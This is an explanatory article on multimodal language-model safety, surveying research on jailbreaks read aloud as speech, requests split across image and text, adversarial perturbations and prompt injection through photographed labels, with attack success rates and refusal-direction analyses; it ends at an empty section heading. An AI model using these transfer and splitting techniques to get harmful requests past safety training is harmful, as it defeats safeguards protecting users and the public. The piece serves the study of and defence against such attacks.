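# Attacks and biases across text, images and audio in multimodal language models, and whether keeping the modalities apart reduces them

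## What is a multimodal model, and what would keeping its modalities apart mean?

A multimodal language model accepts other kinds of input besides text, such as images, audio and video. Each kind of input, including text, is called a modality. For example, a person can photograph a medicine bottle, ask aloud whether the tablets are safe to take with alcohol, and hear an answer. A joint model processes the internal representations of several modalities together in one network. An omni-model is a joint model that takes text, images and audio, and often video.

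Sharing one network affects both security and fairness. Small print in the photo can change how the model responds to the spoken question, and so can the sound of the speaker's voice. One response is to keep the modalities apart for as long as possible and combine only the results. Engineers can do this in several quite different ways, and understanding the differences requires knowing how a photo and a voice enter a language model.

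### One request through a joint model

*SafeSteer* (2026) lists the three parts of the usual design: an encoder that extracts features from the non-text input, a large language model that writes the answer, and a small trainable adapter between the two. Many papers call the adapter a projector and the language model the backbone. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a current system of this type. The medicine-bottle request would pass through it roughly as follows.

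The system turns the recorded question into a spectrogram, a grid showing how much energy the sound has in each of 128 frequency bands, with a new column every 10 milliseconds. An audio encoder then compresses the grid into one vector (a list of numbers) for about every 160 milliseconds of sound, so a five-second question becomes about 31 vectors. A vision encoder turns the photo into vectors too. If the user also typed some text, a tokenizer splits it into pieces from a vocabulary of 250,000, and each piece has its own vector.

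All of these vectors must have the same length before one language model can read them, and producing that common length is the projector's job. In *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) the audio projector is a network of just two layers. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Curse*, write the step out for Qwen2.5-Omni, an earlier model in the Qwen family. If the text yields $n$ vectors of length $d$ and the audio yields $m$, the text block is $T \in \mathbb{R}^{n \times d}$, the audio block is $A \in \mathbb{R}^{m \times d}$, and the backbone receives the two joined end to end:

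$$M = (T, A) \in \mathbb{R}^{(n+m) \times d}$$

A photo adds a third block. The backbone then writes its answer $y$ one token at a time, with probability

$$p_\theta(y \mid M) = \prod_i p_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i}, M)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Every factor in that product depends on the whole of $M$. The photo therefore bears on the probability of each word of the answer, including the words that respond to the spoken question, and the recording bears on the words that describe the photo. In Qwen3.5-Omni a second network finally turns the written answer into speech.

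Designs vary in the details. HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni gives its backbone discrete audio tokens as well as the continuous vectors. *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026), a system for parsing documents and media, uses one encoder with shared weights for all modalities, whereas every other parser in its comparison has a separate encoder for each. Separate encoders are the norm, but they do not keep the modalities apart in a way that matters for safety, because the model combines their outputs before it produces a response.

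### Cascades and late fusion

A cascade avoids the shared representation. A speech recogniser transcribes the question, a captioning model describes the photo, and a text-only language model reads both. Early voice assistants handled speech this way. Chen and colleagues note that a cascade lets developers easily reuse an existing language model, but it loses fine-grained acoustic information and adds delay, since each stage waits for the one before. In the medicine example, the transcript would preserve the question but lose the slurring in the speaker's voice, and the caption might leave out the dosage on the label. The Qwen team gives the theoretical delay before the first piece of spoken reply to an audio question as 235 milliseconds for its smaller model and 435 for its larger one.

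Late fusion goes further and merges only the outputs of separate models. (Early fusion means merging near the input, as the joint models above do.) The notation that Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, use for joint models makes the contrast easy to see. There each input $X_i$ passes through its encoder $E_i$, a function $f_{\text{fuse}}$ combines the encoded features, and an output stage $g$ produces the result:

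$$Y_{\text{joint}} = g\big(f_{\text{fuse}}(E_1(X_1), \ldots, E_n(X_n))\big)$$

In late fusion each input has a complete model $F_i$ of its own, and a rule $h$, perhaps a vote or an average, combines their finished answers:

$$Y_{\text{late}} = h\big(F_1(X_1), \ldots, F_n(X_n)\big)$$

This works well when every model can attempt the same task alone. For example, one model can score how violent a video is from its frames, another can score it from the soundtrack, and the system can average the two scores. It works badly for the medicine bottle, because the image model would not have the user's question and the audio model would not have the image of the bottle.

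Some joint models also partly separate the modalities in their output. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes a split between the network that generates text and the network that generates speech, which allows an external safety filter to check the written answer before anyone hears it. This split does not separate the inputs.

### Why safety training on text may not reach the other inputs

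Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. If most of the training examples are text, whether the model also refuses the same request as speech or as an image depends on how well that training generalises, and there are reasons to doubt that it always generalises well enough.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, calls the underlying problem mismatched generalization. A model can understand an input that its safety training didn't cover. The problem predates multimodal models. Vassilev and colleagues describe an earlier attack on text chatbots in which drawing a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters avoided the refusal that the plain word would have triggered.

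The order in which developers build joint models makes the same failure plausible for images and audio. The Qwen team starts with a finished language model, freezes it, and trains the encoders to produce vectors that the frozen model can use. It then unfreezes everything and trains the parts together. The encoders' training rewards vectors that lead to the right text, but it does not directly require the vectors for a dangerous spoken request to trigger a refusal whenever the written version would.

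Such transfer is not automatic. After the first round of post-training, the Qwen team still found a "substantial gap" in quality between answers to spoken questions and answers to written ones. It narrowed the gap by training the model to answer each spoken question with the answer generated for its written version. The team describes three post-training stages for the text-writing network, aimed at domain skills, consistency between speech and text, and the quality of long conversations. None is a dedicated safety stage, although any of them could include safety examples. If helpfulness needed separate training to carry over from text to speech, refusal may well need it too.

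Direct measurements on images show the same pattern for some models. In *MMAligner* (2026), the average refusal rate of four open models on unsafe inputs fell by 31.61% when the inputs went from text alone to text with images. Two of the four, LLaVA and LLaVA-NeXT, refused fewer than 5% of the multimodal versions. The researchers compared 972 pairs of prompts to rule out the explanation that the image versions expressed the harmful intent less clearly. In one case from *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a model understood an image but did not apply its usual caution to it. It correctly recognised the object in the photo as a firearm and still suggested component swaps.

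However, the gap is not universal. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), which tests safety over several turns of conversation, compared models including LLaMA-3.2-90B and Claude Opus 4.5 across modalities. The stronger models showed more safety awareness when they had the image than when language alone conveyed the risk. There is also a theoretical reason to expect some transfer from text to speech. Chen and colleagues point out that training pushes speech towards regions of the representation space that the language model already handles well. Refusals learned from text could therefore carry over to speech, and so could weaknesses to text attacks.

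### Attacks, attackers and rates

A jailbreak is an input meant to make a model produce content it was trained to refuse. The attacker is normally the user. In a prompt injection, the user is often the victim. Someone else puts instructions in material the model reads, such as a line on the medicine label addressed to the model, and the model follows them. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection, and they also use "prompt injection" for a user overriding the application designer's instructions. They attribute the indirect form to generative models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. In a joint model, the photo and the question are both rows of $M$, and the model has to learn from training which rows to treat as instructions.

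An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to alter the model's output. Jain and colleagues write the altered input as $X_i + \delta_i$ and limit the size of the change to a budget, $\|\delta_i\|_p \le \epsilon_i$. The choice of $p$ determines what counts as small. With $p = \infty$ the attacker may change every pixel very slightly, while with $p = 0$ the attacker may change only a few pixels. The same technique can be used for a jailbreak, for a prompt injection or simply to make the model misread a picture. Carlini and Wagner had already applied it to audio in 2018, making a speech recogniser transcribe recordings as any text they chose, though the altered recordings remained very similar to the originals.

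What an attacker can do depends on access. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including its parameters, and can compute gradients, which show the direction in which to change each pixel or sound sample for the greatest effect. A black-box attacker, such as a customer of a commercial service, can only submit inputs and observe outputs, and so either searches by trial and error or builds the attack on a different, open model and hopes that it transfers. Grey-box attackers have partial knowledge of the system, and they may be more common than a product's closed status suggests. Jain and colleagues warn that encoders inherit the weaknesses of the models they are built from. HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni's audio encoder, for instance, starts from Whisper-large-v3, a speech model that anyone can download. Attackers also differ in which inputs they control, and Chen and colleagues separately test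 an attacker who can reach the model only through audio.

An attacker's knowledge of the defence matters as much as their knowledge of the model. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence, and Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of published defences that looked strong against weak attackers but failed against stronger ones. Of the 65 peer-reviewed works that Jain and colleagues tabulate, 58 involve images or video and only 9 involve audio, so claims about audio rest on much less evidence.

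The experiments often report an attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts that produce the output the attacker wanted, and a refusal rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. The two do not add up to 100%, because a model can fail to refuse and still not produce what the attacker wanted, for example when it misunderstands the picture. The success rate also depends on whether it is calculated per attempt or per request. If a tester tries 100 harmful requests in three versions each, and 60 of the requests succeed in exactly one version, the success rate is 20% per attempt but 60% per request. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of Adversarial Robustness in Multimodal Large Language Models*, found no consensus on the definition of safety or of adversarial robustness in this field, so figures from different papers are rarely directly comparable.

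### Two different things called bias

Papers on multimodal models use "bias" for two largely unrelated phenomena. One is social bias, a systematic difference in how a model treats or describes groups of people. For example, a model might regularly give fuller answers about the medicine bottle to speakers with one accent than to speakers with another. Researchers measure social bias by varying the group and holding everything else fixed.

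Modality preference is a model's tendency to rely on one modality over another when they conflict. For example, a user says the tablets in a photo are paracetamol, but the label reads ibuprofen, and the model has to rely on one of them. Measuring this preference requires contradictory inputs, but not comparisons between groups of people. Sun, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, treat the dominance of one channel, such as text, over another as a weakness that attackers exploit. One input can also interfere with how a model handles another without contradicting it. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Modality Interference in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) concerns cases in which irrelevant material in one modality distorts a decision that should be based on another.

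A remedy for one kind of bias may not fix the other. Replacing the recording with a transcript removes the accent from what the language model reads, but it doesn't settle whether the model should trust the transcript or the label when they conflict.

### Four designs that "segregation" can mean

"Modality segregation" is not a settled technical term. It can cover any design that processes, checks or grants authority to each modality separately before combining the results, and at least four designs fit that description:

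1. *Late fusion.* Separate models each handle one modality from start to finish, and the system merges only their outputs.
2. *Conversion to text.* A cascade turns speech into a transcript and images into descriptions, and the language model reads nothing else.
3. *A separate check on each input.* A guard model, which is a separate model that classifies material as safe or unsafe, inspects the photo, the recording and the text one at a time. The joint model then receives whatever passes.
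4. *Limits on authority.* The joint model still reads everything, but only some inputs may give it instructions, and it should treat the rest purely as information.

Late fusion and conversion to text change where the modalities first meet. The other two approaches leave the joint model unchanged and put controls around it, which go by several names. Vassilev and colleagues suggest multiple language models with different permissions. Sun and colleagues use the term "compartmentalization" for limiting the privileges of each modality and each software agent so that a compromise of one does not spread. A post on a personal security blog, *Multimodal prompt injection*, recommends cleaning each input separately and isolating language models from one another.

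The four designs are supported by different evidence, and a good result for one doesn't show that the others work. They also fail in different cases. In the medicine-bottle request, the patient speaks the instruction, so a rule against following any instructions in audio would block both the patient's question and the attacker's recording.

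## Why can a request refused in writing succeed as an image or a recording?

If a model represents a photographed or spoken request differently from the same request in writing, the refusals it learned on text may not trigger. If it represents them alike, the refusals carry over, but so do the wording tricks that already defeat them in text. Making the representations more similar therefore reduces the first problem but worsens the second.

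### When the representation drifts away from text

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, and at each layer every token has a vector called its hidden state. In *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) used the hidden state of the last input token as a summary of the whole request, since by that point the model has processed everything the user sent. They looked for two directions in the space of these vectors. One is associated with refusal, and the other is the direction in which a request's vector shifts when the request arrives as something other than text.

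A refusal direction usually means the direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones and goes with refusing. Guo and colleagues estimated theirs more narrowly. They gave each model 520 harmful written instructions from AdvBench, a standard benchmark, and sorted them by whether the model refused or complied. At layer $l$, the refusal direction is the difference between the average hidden states of the two groups:

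$$r^l = \mu^l_{\text{refused}} - \mu^l_{\text{complied}}$$

The dot product of a new input's hidden state with $r^l$ then serves as a refusal score. The second average may rest on few examples, because a model that reliably refuses harmful text complies with few AdvBench instructions. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, one of the three models in the drift experiments, gave no refusal phrase for about 8% of plainly written harmful requests from another benchmark. The same rate on AdvBench would leave roughly 40 instructions in the complied group.

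For the second direction, Guo and colleagues used 472 harmful requests from Omni-SafetyBench, which expresses each request in many formats. They subtracted the hidden state of the written version $x_t$ from that of the non-text version $x_o$ and averaged over all pairs:

$$g^l_{\text{raw}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|} \sum_{(x_t, x_o) \in \mathcal{P}} \big( h^l(x_o) - h^l(x_t) \big)$$

Part of this average shift may run along the refusal direction. Removing that part leaves the drift direction $g^l$, which is perpendicular to $r^l$. If refusal lies to the east and the average shift is three units west and four units north, $g^l$ keeps only the four units north. This sets aside the simplest way an image could weaken refusal, which is to move a request straight towards compliance, and leaves open whether perpendicular movement weakens refusal too.

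Drift appears to depend on the modality of the input. In Guo and colleagues' plot of drift against refusal score for MiniCPM-o-4.5, inputs from each modality fell within their own range of drift whether or not the model refused them, and image-only requests were furthest from text. Refused and complied-with requests had clearly different refusal scores when drift was small, but the scores overlapped when it was large, which the researchers call safety geometry collapse. Unlike a jailbreak, it requires no special skill from the user, because the format itself causes the drift.

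Guo and colleagues measured the overlap with a silhouette coefficient, a standard measure of how well two groups separate. For each input, let $a$ be its average distance from the other members of its own group and $b$ its average distance from the other group. The input's value is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, and the coefficient is the average of these values. An input 1 unit from its own group and 4 from the other gets 0.75, while one equally far from both gets 0. They calculated the coefficient on the refusal scores of inputs with similar amounts of drift. In all three models, the coefficient fell and the attack success rate rose as drift increased. They show these results as curves and don't give a single number for how much separation the models lose.

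Both groups in this comparison consist of harmful requests, so the measure tracks how far drift blurs the line between requests a model refuses and those it complies with. It doesn't show whether the model can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. There is some sign that it can, because when the researchers subtracted part of the drift, unsafe compliance generally fell, and harmful inputs moved towards refusal much more than benign ones did.

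Each modality has its own range of drift, so drift and modality largely change together along the curve. Other differences between images and speech, such as the amount of safety training on each, could therefore produce a similar curve. The intervention gives better evidence that drift itself contributes, because it changes the drift while holding the input fixed.

On held-out requests from Omni-SafetyBench, image inputs succeeded much more often than audio inputs against the unmodified models. The rates were 82.1% for images and 56.6% for audio against Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, 86.4% and 57.6% against MiniCPM-o-4.5, and 83.8% and 20.8% against Qwen3-Omni. These percentages cover only responses where a judge model classified the target as having understood the request, so a model doesn't appear safe merely because it misread the picture. The comparison has no text-only column, so it doesn't show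 how these rates differ from those for written requests.

A common explanation for such results is that developers include too few harmful images and recordings in safety training. Guo and colleagues accept that this matters but argue that it is incomplete. Their best evidence is that the refusal directions they estimated separately for each modality were very similar, especially at the final layer. There would be little reason for this similarity if the models had learned refusal for text alone, or a separate kind of refusal for each modality. Instead, one refusal mechanism seems to serve every modality and to work less reliably on inputs that have drifted. The two explanations are compatible, since more training on harmful images might work by teaching the model to refuse despite the drift.

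The analysis uses one drift direction for images, audio, video and their combinations. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that each may shift differently, so a single direction could miss part of the shift for any one of them.

### When speech and text look alike

Chen and colleagues start from the opposite case, in which training has given a spoken request nearly the same internal representation as its written version. As a result, text jailbreaks also work in speech, which they call the alignment curse. "Alignment" here means the match between modalities, not alignment with human values.

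Their theorem measures the match with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies how much one probability distribution $P$ differs from another, $Q$. When there are finitely many possibilities $i$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i) \ln \frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and grows when $P$ gives substantial weight to outcomes that are unlikely under $Q$. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ usually changes the value, so the divergence isn't a distance in the ordinary sense.

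As a simplified example, imagine that every representation falls into one of two regions, A and B. Spoken requests land in A 60% of the time and in B 40% of the time. For written requests the shares are reversed. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{audio}} \,\|\, P_{\text{text}}) = 0.6 \ln \frac{0.6}{0.4} + 0.4 \ln \frac{0.4}{0.6} \approx 0.08$$

Chen and colleagues prove that if this divergence is at most $\delta$, then for any set $U$ of possible outputs, such as all unsafe answers,

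$$\big| \Pr\nolimits_{\text{audio}}(Y \in U) - \Pr\nolimits_{\text{text}}(Y \in U) \big| \le \sqrt{\delta/2}$$

With $\delta = 0.08$, the right-hand side is $\sqrt{0.04} = 0.20$, so a jailbreak that works 70% of the time in writing must work at least 50% of the time when spoken. The two-region example comes very close to this limit. If the model always answers unsafely from region A and never from region B, it gives unsafe answers to 60% of spoken requests and 40% of written ones, a difference of 0.20.

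To prove this, let $f(z)$ be the probability that the model produces an output in $U$ from the representation $z$. The overall probability for speech is the average of $f$ over the spoken representations, and the probability for text is its average over the written ones. Because $f$ lies between 0 and 1, these averages differ by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions of representations, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any event. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, that distance is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$.

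The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The spoken and written requests have identical content, as when a text-to-speech program reads a prompt accurately. An attacker who alters the sound itself falls outside this case. Jain and colleagues describe attacks called adversarial illusions, in which an input that appears benign has a representation aligned with some unrelated concept from another modality.
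- Both kinds of input reach a shared representation space in the middle-to-late layers, and the model's output depends on the input only through its representation there.
- The divergence is small. At $\delta = 2$ the limit is 1, which rules out nothing, since two probabilities can never differ by more than that. Even at $\delta = 0.5$ the two rates could be 50 percentage points apart.

Small divergence is also sufficient but not necessary for a jailbreak to transfer. KL divergence reflects every difference between the representations, including a speaker's tone, and many of these differences may not affect whether the model refuses. A jailbreak can therefore transfer even when the theorem doesn't guarantee it. In a cascade, where the language model receives only a transcript, Chen and colleagues put $\delta$ at zero.

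The proof is not specific to attacks, so it also applies to defences. If the probability of unsafe output is at most $\varepsilon$ for text, it is at most $\varepsilon + \sqrt{\delta/2}$ for speech. With $\delta = 0.08$, a model that answers 5% of written attacks unsafely could answer up to 25% of the spoken versions unsafely. This divergence is small enough to guarantee a fairly effective spoken jailbreak but too large to guarantee a good spoken defence. Chen and colleagues leave testing this corollary experimentally to future work and warn that attacks on the audio signal may break the match it relies on.

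### What happened when researchers read text attacks aloud

Chen and colleagues tested jailbreak transfer with the 100 misuse behaviours in JailbreakBench, which cover ten categories. Their targets were four open omni-models (Qwen2.5-Omni in two sizes, Qwen3-Omni and InteractiveOmni) and one proprietary model, a June 2025 preview of GPT-4o with audio. The attacker had only black-box access.

They chose three existing text attacks. PAP rewrites a request using persuasion techniques. ReNeLLM rewrites it and nests it inside another task, such as completing code. AutoDAN-Turbo discovers attack strategies automatically and keeps a library of those that work. A text-to-speech model then turned the resulting prompts into recordings. The table gives average harmfulness over the five models, not the share of attacks that succeeded. Harmfulness is scored from 0 to 1 by how specifically and convincingly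 a response fulfils the harmful request.

| Request | Written | Read aloud |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plain request, no attack | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| PAP | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| ReNeLLM | 0.71 | 0.45 |

The first row shows that merely speaking a harmful request, rather than writing it, barely changed the result. The models omitted a refusal phrase in 26% of responses to speech, against 10% for text, but the responses were hardly more harmful on average. The recordings that were dangerous were so because they used wording that already worked in writing.

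This seems to conflict with the much higher audio rates that Guo and colleagues report, but part of the difference comes from the scoring. Their 20.8% for Qwen3-Omni is close to the result of the JailbreakBench experiment, in which 20% of plain spoken requests drew no refusal phrase. Yet the average harmfulness of the responses in that experiment was only 0.04. Counting every failure to refuse as a success therefore makes the model look far more vulnerable than rating what it said. Scoring can't explain the whole difference, because the corresponding figures for Qwen2.5-Omni-3B are 56.6% and 26%. The choice of requests probably matters as well.

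Chen and colleagues compared the spoken text attacks with four methods designed for audio. Two of these, which also need access to the text input, scored 0.62 on average. One conceals a harmful word by spelling it out in the recording, and the other spreads the request over a recorded dialogue. The two methods that need only audio scored much lower. Embedding the request in a spoken story scored 0.24, and altering features of the recording such as accent, speed and background noise scored 0.23.

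Spoken PAP was therefore the strongest audio attack on average, while spoken AutoDAN-Turbo roughly equalled the better audio methods and spoken ReNeLLM was weaker than them. These results support using text attacks read aloud as a serious baseline, though they don't show that such attacks generally beat methods built for sound.

The researchers also tested an attacker who can reach the target only through audio, as with a voice assistant. They took prompts that had scored at least 0.75 on Qwen3-Omni and played spoken versions to the other four models. PAP averaged 0.71, AutoDAN-Turbo 0.58 and ReNeLLM 0.48, compared with 0.27 for the spoken stories and 0.21 for edited speech. The comparison somewhat favours the transferred attacks, because they used only prompts that had already succeeded on one model, while the two audio methods were tested on the full set of behaviours. However, PAP's lead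 is large enough that this selection seems unlikely to explain all of it.

### Does a closer match predict a better attack?

Chen and colleagues estimated the KL divergence for two of the models. The table below lists their estimates with the harmfulness scores. The "limit" column is $\sqrt{\delta/2}$. The comparison is valid in principle because the proof also holds for an average score between 0 and 1.

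| Model and attack | Estimated KL | Limit | Written | Read aloud | Drop |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, PAP | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, ReNeLLM | 3.33 | none | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| InteractiveOmni, PAP | 3.40 | none | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| InteractiveOmni, AutoDAN-Turbo | 3.13 | none | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
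| InteractiveOmni, ReNeLLM | 3.37 | none | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.47 |

The results broadly fit the theory. The drop is smallest where the representations of speech and text match most closely, and every attack loses more than half its effect on InteractiveOmni, which represents the two quite differently. But the divergence doesn't reliably predict the size of the drop. On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, AutoDAN-Turbo and ReNeLLM lose almost the same amount of their effect, even though their estimated divergences differ by a factor of 15.

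ReNeLLM is particularly weak as a recording because its prompts depend on brackets, line breaks and other formatting, which a text-to-speech program may skip or read out as words. The spoken prompt then no longer has the same content as the written one, so the theorem's first assumption fails. ReNeLLM's score fell less on the two most capable models in the experiment, from 0.88 to 0.74 on Qwen3-Omni and from 0.80 to 0.69 on GPT-4o.

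The divergence between the full spoken and written representations may be larger than the table suggests. Chen and colleagues estimated it from the predicted probabilities of a classifier trained to tell the two apart. They first compressed each representation to 15 dimensions, because the estimates become unstable with more, and compression can discard differences between two distributions but can't add any. An estimate of 0.02 is therefore consistent with the theorem's condition but doesn't establish that it holds.

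InteractiveOmni also shows that a poor match between modalities is not enough to keep a model safe. The mismatch helped it resist spoken text attacks better than the other models did, but did little against attacks designed for audio. The dialogue attack still scored 0.69 on it, and the spelling attack scored 0.63.

Qwen3-Omni has both problems. Guo and colleagues found that it failed to refuse 83.8% of the harmful image inputs it understood but only 20.8% of the audio ones, which suggests that its text refusals carry over to speech much better than to images. In the JailbreakBench experiment, the same close connection between speech and text left it vulnerable to spoken PAP, which scored 0.82, against 0.88 in writing. Chen and colleagues tested no images, so their results don't show whether text jailbreaks carry over to pictures of text in the same way.

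### What developers report about current commercial models

The experiments above mostly use open models, because researchers need access to a model's hidden states to measure them. For commercial systems, *Beyond Text* (Kumar, Jena and colleagues at Enkrypt AI, 2025) compared seven frontier models in October 2025 and found that simple visual or acoustic changes could get harmful requests past safety training that blocked nearly all of them in plain text. Developers have since released newer models, and their safety documents only partly describe what has changed.

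OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes tests with disallowed requests that combine text and images, scored by the share of responses that a classifier labels safe. It reports that GPT-6 Astra generally improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that a decline in the hate category was not statistically significant. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page for developers lists only text and images as inputs, so audio requests don't apply to this model.

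Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* is more useful in one respect, because it reports text and image safety separately. Compared with Gemini 3.0 Pro, the text measure changed by 0.10 percentage points and the image measure by 0.33 points in the opposite direction. Both changes are small, and Google describes the overall safety results as consistent with the earlier model's. The figures describe an older system, since Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page also lists cards for Gemini 3.8 Audio and Gemini 4 Argon.

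Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 maintained a high rate of harmless responses to single-turn harmful requests while rarely refusing benign ones. That headline result doesn't distinguish image requests from text requests.

These figures mostly show whether a new model is safer than the last one. To measure the gap between modalities, a test would have to give the same model the same harmful request as text, as an image and, where the model accepts it, as speech. A model could improve on every image test from one version to the next and still refuse a written request more reliably than the same request as an image.

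## Are combined inputs riskier than any single one?

Each test so far has sent a whole request through one format, such as writing or speech, but an attacker can also spread a harmful request across several inputs. The combination may be riskier than any single input because each input adds some risk. A stronger claim is that there is a statistical interaction, meaning that the combined effect goes beyond what the separate effects predict.

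### Measuring an interaction

Suppose an attacker can alter the image, the text, both or neither. Let $r_{00}$ be the rate of unsafe answers with neither altered, $r_{10}$ the rate with only the image altered, $r_{01}$ the rate with only the text altered, and $r_{11}$ the rate with both. If the separate effects simply add up, the rate for both should be $r_{10} + r_{01} - r_{00}$. The interaction is the difference between the measured rate and that prediction:

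$$I = r_{11} - (r_{10} + r_{01} - r_{00})$$

For example, if the first three rates are 5%, 15% and 20%, the image attack adds 10 points, the text attack adds 15, and the predicted rate for both together is 30%. A measured rate of 50% would be an interaction of +20 points, meaning the attacks reinforce each other. A measured rate of 22% would be an interaction of −8 points, meaning the attacks' effects overlap, although the combination would still be riskier than either attack alone.

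Whether combined attacks succeed more often than expected from their separate success rates depends on how the expected rate is calculated. If two attacks succeed 70% and 60% of the time from a base rate of zero, adding the rates gives an impossible 130%. If the attacks succeed independently, the chance that at least one works is $1 - 0.3 \times 0.4 = 88\%$. Either comparison needs the success rates with neither attack, each attack alone, and both together.

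*Understanding Adversarial Weakness in Vision-Language Models*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, reports all four conditions for adversarial perturbations. The researchers tested CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in a shared space, on deciding whether captioned memes were hateful. They used two standard attacks that follow the model's gradients. FGSM takes one step, and PGD takes many small ones. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of flagged memes that are hateful with the share of hateful memes that the model flags. The last row of the table applies the additive prediction.

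| Input attacked | F1 under FGSM | F1 under PGD |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neither | 75.00 | 75.00 |
| Image | 64.00 | 62.34 |
| Text | 63.55 | 62.29 |
| Both | 62.60 | 61.12 |
| Both, if the losses added up | 52.55 | 49.63 |

Under FGSM, attacking each input alone lowered F1 by 11.00 and 11.45 points. If those losses added up, attacking both would give an F1 of about 52.6. The actual figure was 62.6, so attacking the second input did little further damage. Combining the losses proportionally instead predicts about 54, which leads to the same conclusion. The two attacks may have made the model misclassify many of the same memes, and a meme the model already gets wrong can't lower the score again.

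Attacking the text lowered F1 very slightly more than attacking the images, which doesn't support the paper's conclusion that images are the weaker side. The paper also gives conflicting evidence on whether protecting one side helps. After the researchers retrained only the image encoder, F1 with both inputs attacked was 62.12 under FGSM, no better than before, but 71.76 under PGD. CLIP doesn't write answers or refuse requests, so although the attacks' effects overlap here, they could still reinforce each other in a model that has to recognise a harmful request.

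### AdvBench-Omni

Wang, Li and colleagues tested refusal directly in *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* (2026). Their dataset, AdvBench-Omni, released in February 2026, presents each of the 520 harmful AdvBench requests in 11 versions. Four versions use a single modality (text, image, audio or video), and the other seven combine two or three. The dataset also includes 500 benign requests in the same 11 versions, for a total of 11,220 items.

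The researchers wanted to change the format of the request but not its meaning, so they avoided AI-generated illustrations, which can drift from the original. The image version shows the request as black text on a white background, the video version shows the same text with a blank second before and after it, and the audio version is synthetic speech.

For the combined versions, the researchers had GPT-5 split each request into a general instruction and the specific content it refers to. If each input contained the whole request, a model could read one and ignore the other. In one benign example, a request for a story about a brave knight becomes a written request for a story about the character in the image, and the image contains the words "a brave knight".

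In tests of two open omni-models, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B refused more than 90% of harmful requests in a single modality but only about 75% of those that combined modalities. MiniCPM-o-2.6 refused about 50% of the combined requests. A separate baseline for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B gives 83.7% for text with audio, 78.9% for text with an image and 74.2% for text with video.

"Refused" is slightly imprecise here, because the judge model also counted harmless or irrelevant answers as safe. A model that misunderstood a split request and gave a harmless answer would therefore be scored as if it had refused. If splitting caused more such misunderstandings, the real gap would be larger than the reported one.

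The choice of judge may matter more. Wang, Li and colleagues checked their main judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, by having LLaMAGuard-3, a guard model, rate a subset of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's responses. On HoliSafe, which pairs images with text, the refusal rate was 48.2% according to the main judge and 92.6% according to the guard model. On a benchmark of text with video, the rates were 57.9% and 100%. The researchers present this check as support for their repair method, but it also shows that the apparent safety of combined inputs can depend heavily on the judge. They didn't repeat the check on AdvBench-Omni.

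### A weaker refusal signal

To look for a cause, Wang, Li and colleagues examined the hidden states of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. They estimated its refusal direction in the usual way, as the average for harmful requests minus the average for benign ones. With $v$ as the direction estimated from text, they measured the refusal signal of an input $x$ at layer $l$ as

$$p_l(x) = \frac{(h_l(x) - \bar{h}^l_{\text{safe}}) \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

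where $\bar{h}^l_{\text{safe}}$ is the average hidden state for benign requests. On this scale the average benign written request scores 0 and the average harmful one scores 1.

Scores for harmful requests in a single modality stayed above 0.9 after layer 16. Scores for combined requests rose to about 0.95 at layer 12, then dropped sharply and recovered only to about 0.7. The model therefore seems to detect the harm partway through processing and then partly lose the signal, which the researchers call mid-layer dissolution.

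They then estimated a separate refusal vector for each kind of input and compared it with the text vector. Two vectors can differ in direction, length or both.

| Input | Cosine similarity to text vector | Length relative to text vector |
|---|---:|---:|
| Audio | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| Image | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Text combined with one other modality | 0.73–0.86 | 0.45–0.72 |

For combined inputs, the direction of the refusal signal changed moderately, by about 31 to 43 degrees, but its length fell to between 45% and 72% of its value for text. Wang, Li and colleagues attribute 88.3% of the variation in the signal to length and 9.8% to direction. The model appears to use broadly the same refusal direction for combined inputs, but more weakly. The researchers based a repair method, OmniSteer, on this finding.

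A shorter vector means that the average harmful and average benign requests are closer together. If the two groups were 10 units apart as text, they would be 4.5 to 7.2 units apart as combined inputs. Either crossing between modalities or the way the researchers split the requests could cause this. Splitting replaces the specific wording in both groups with general phrases about "the task in the image", which makes the groups more similar before the model processes them.

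### Is the cause the combination or the split?

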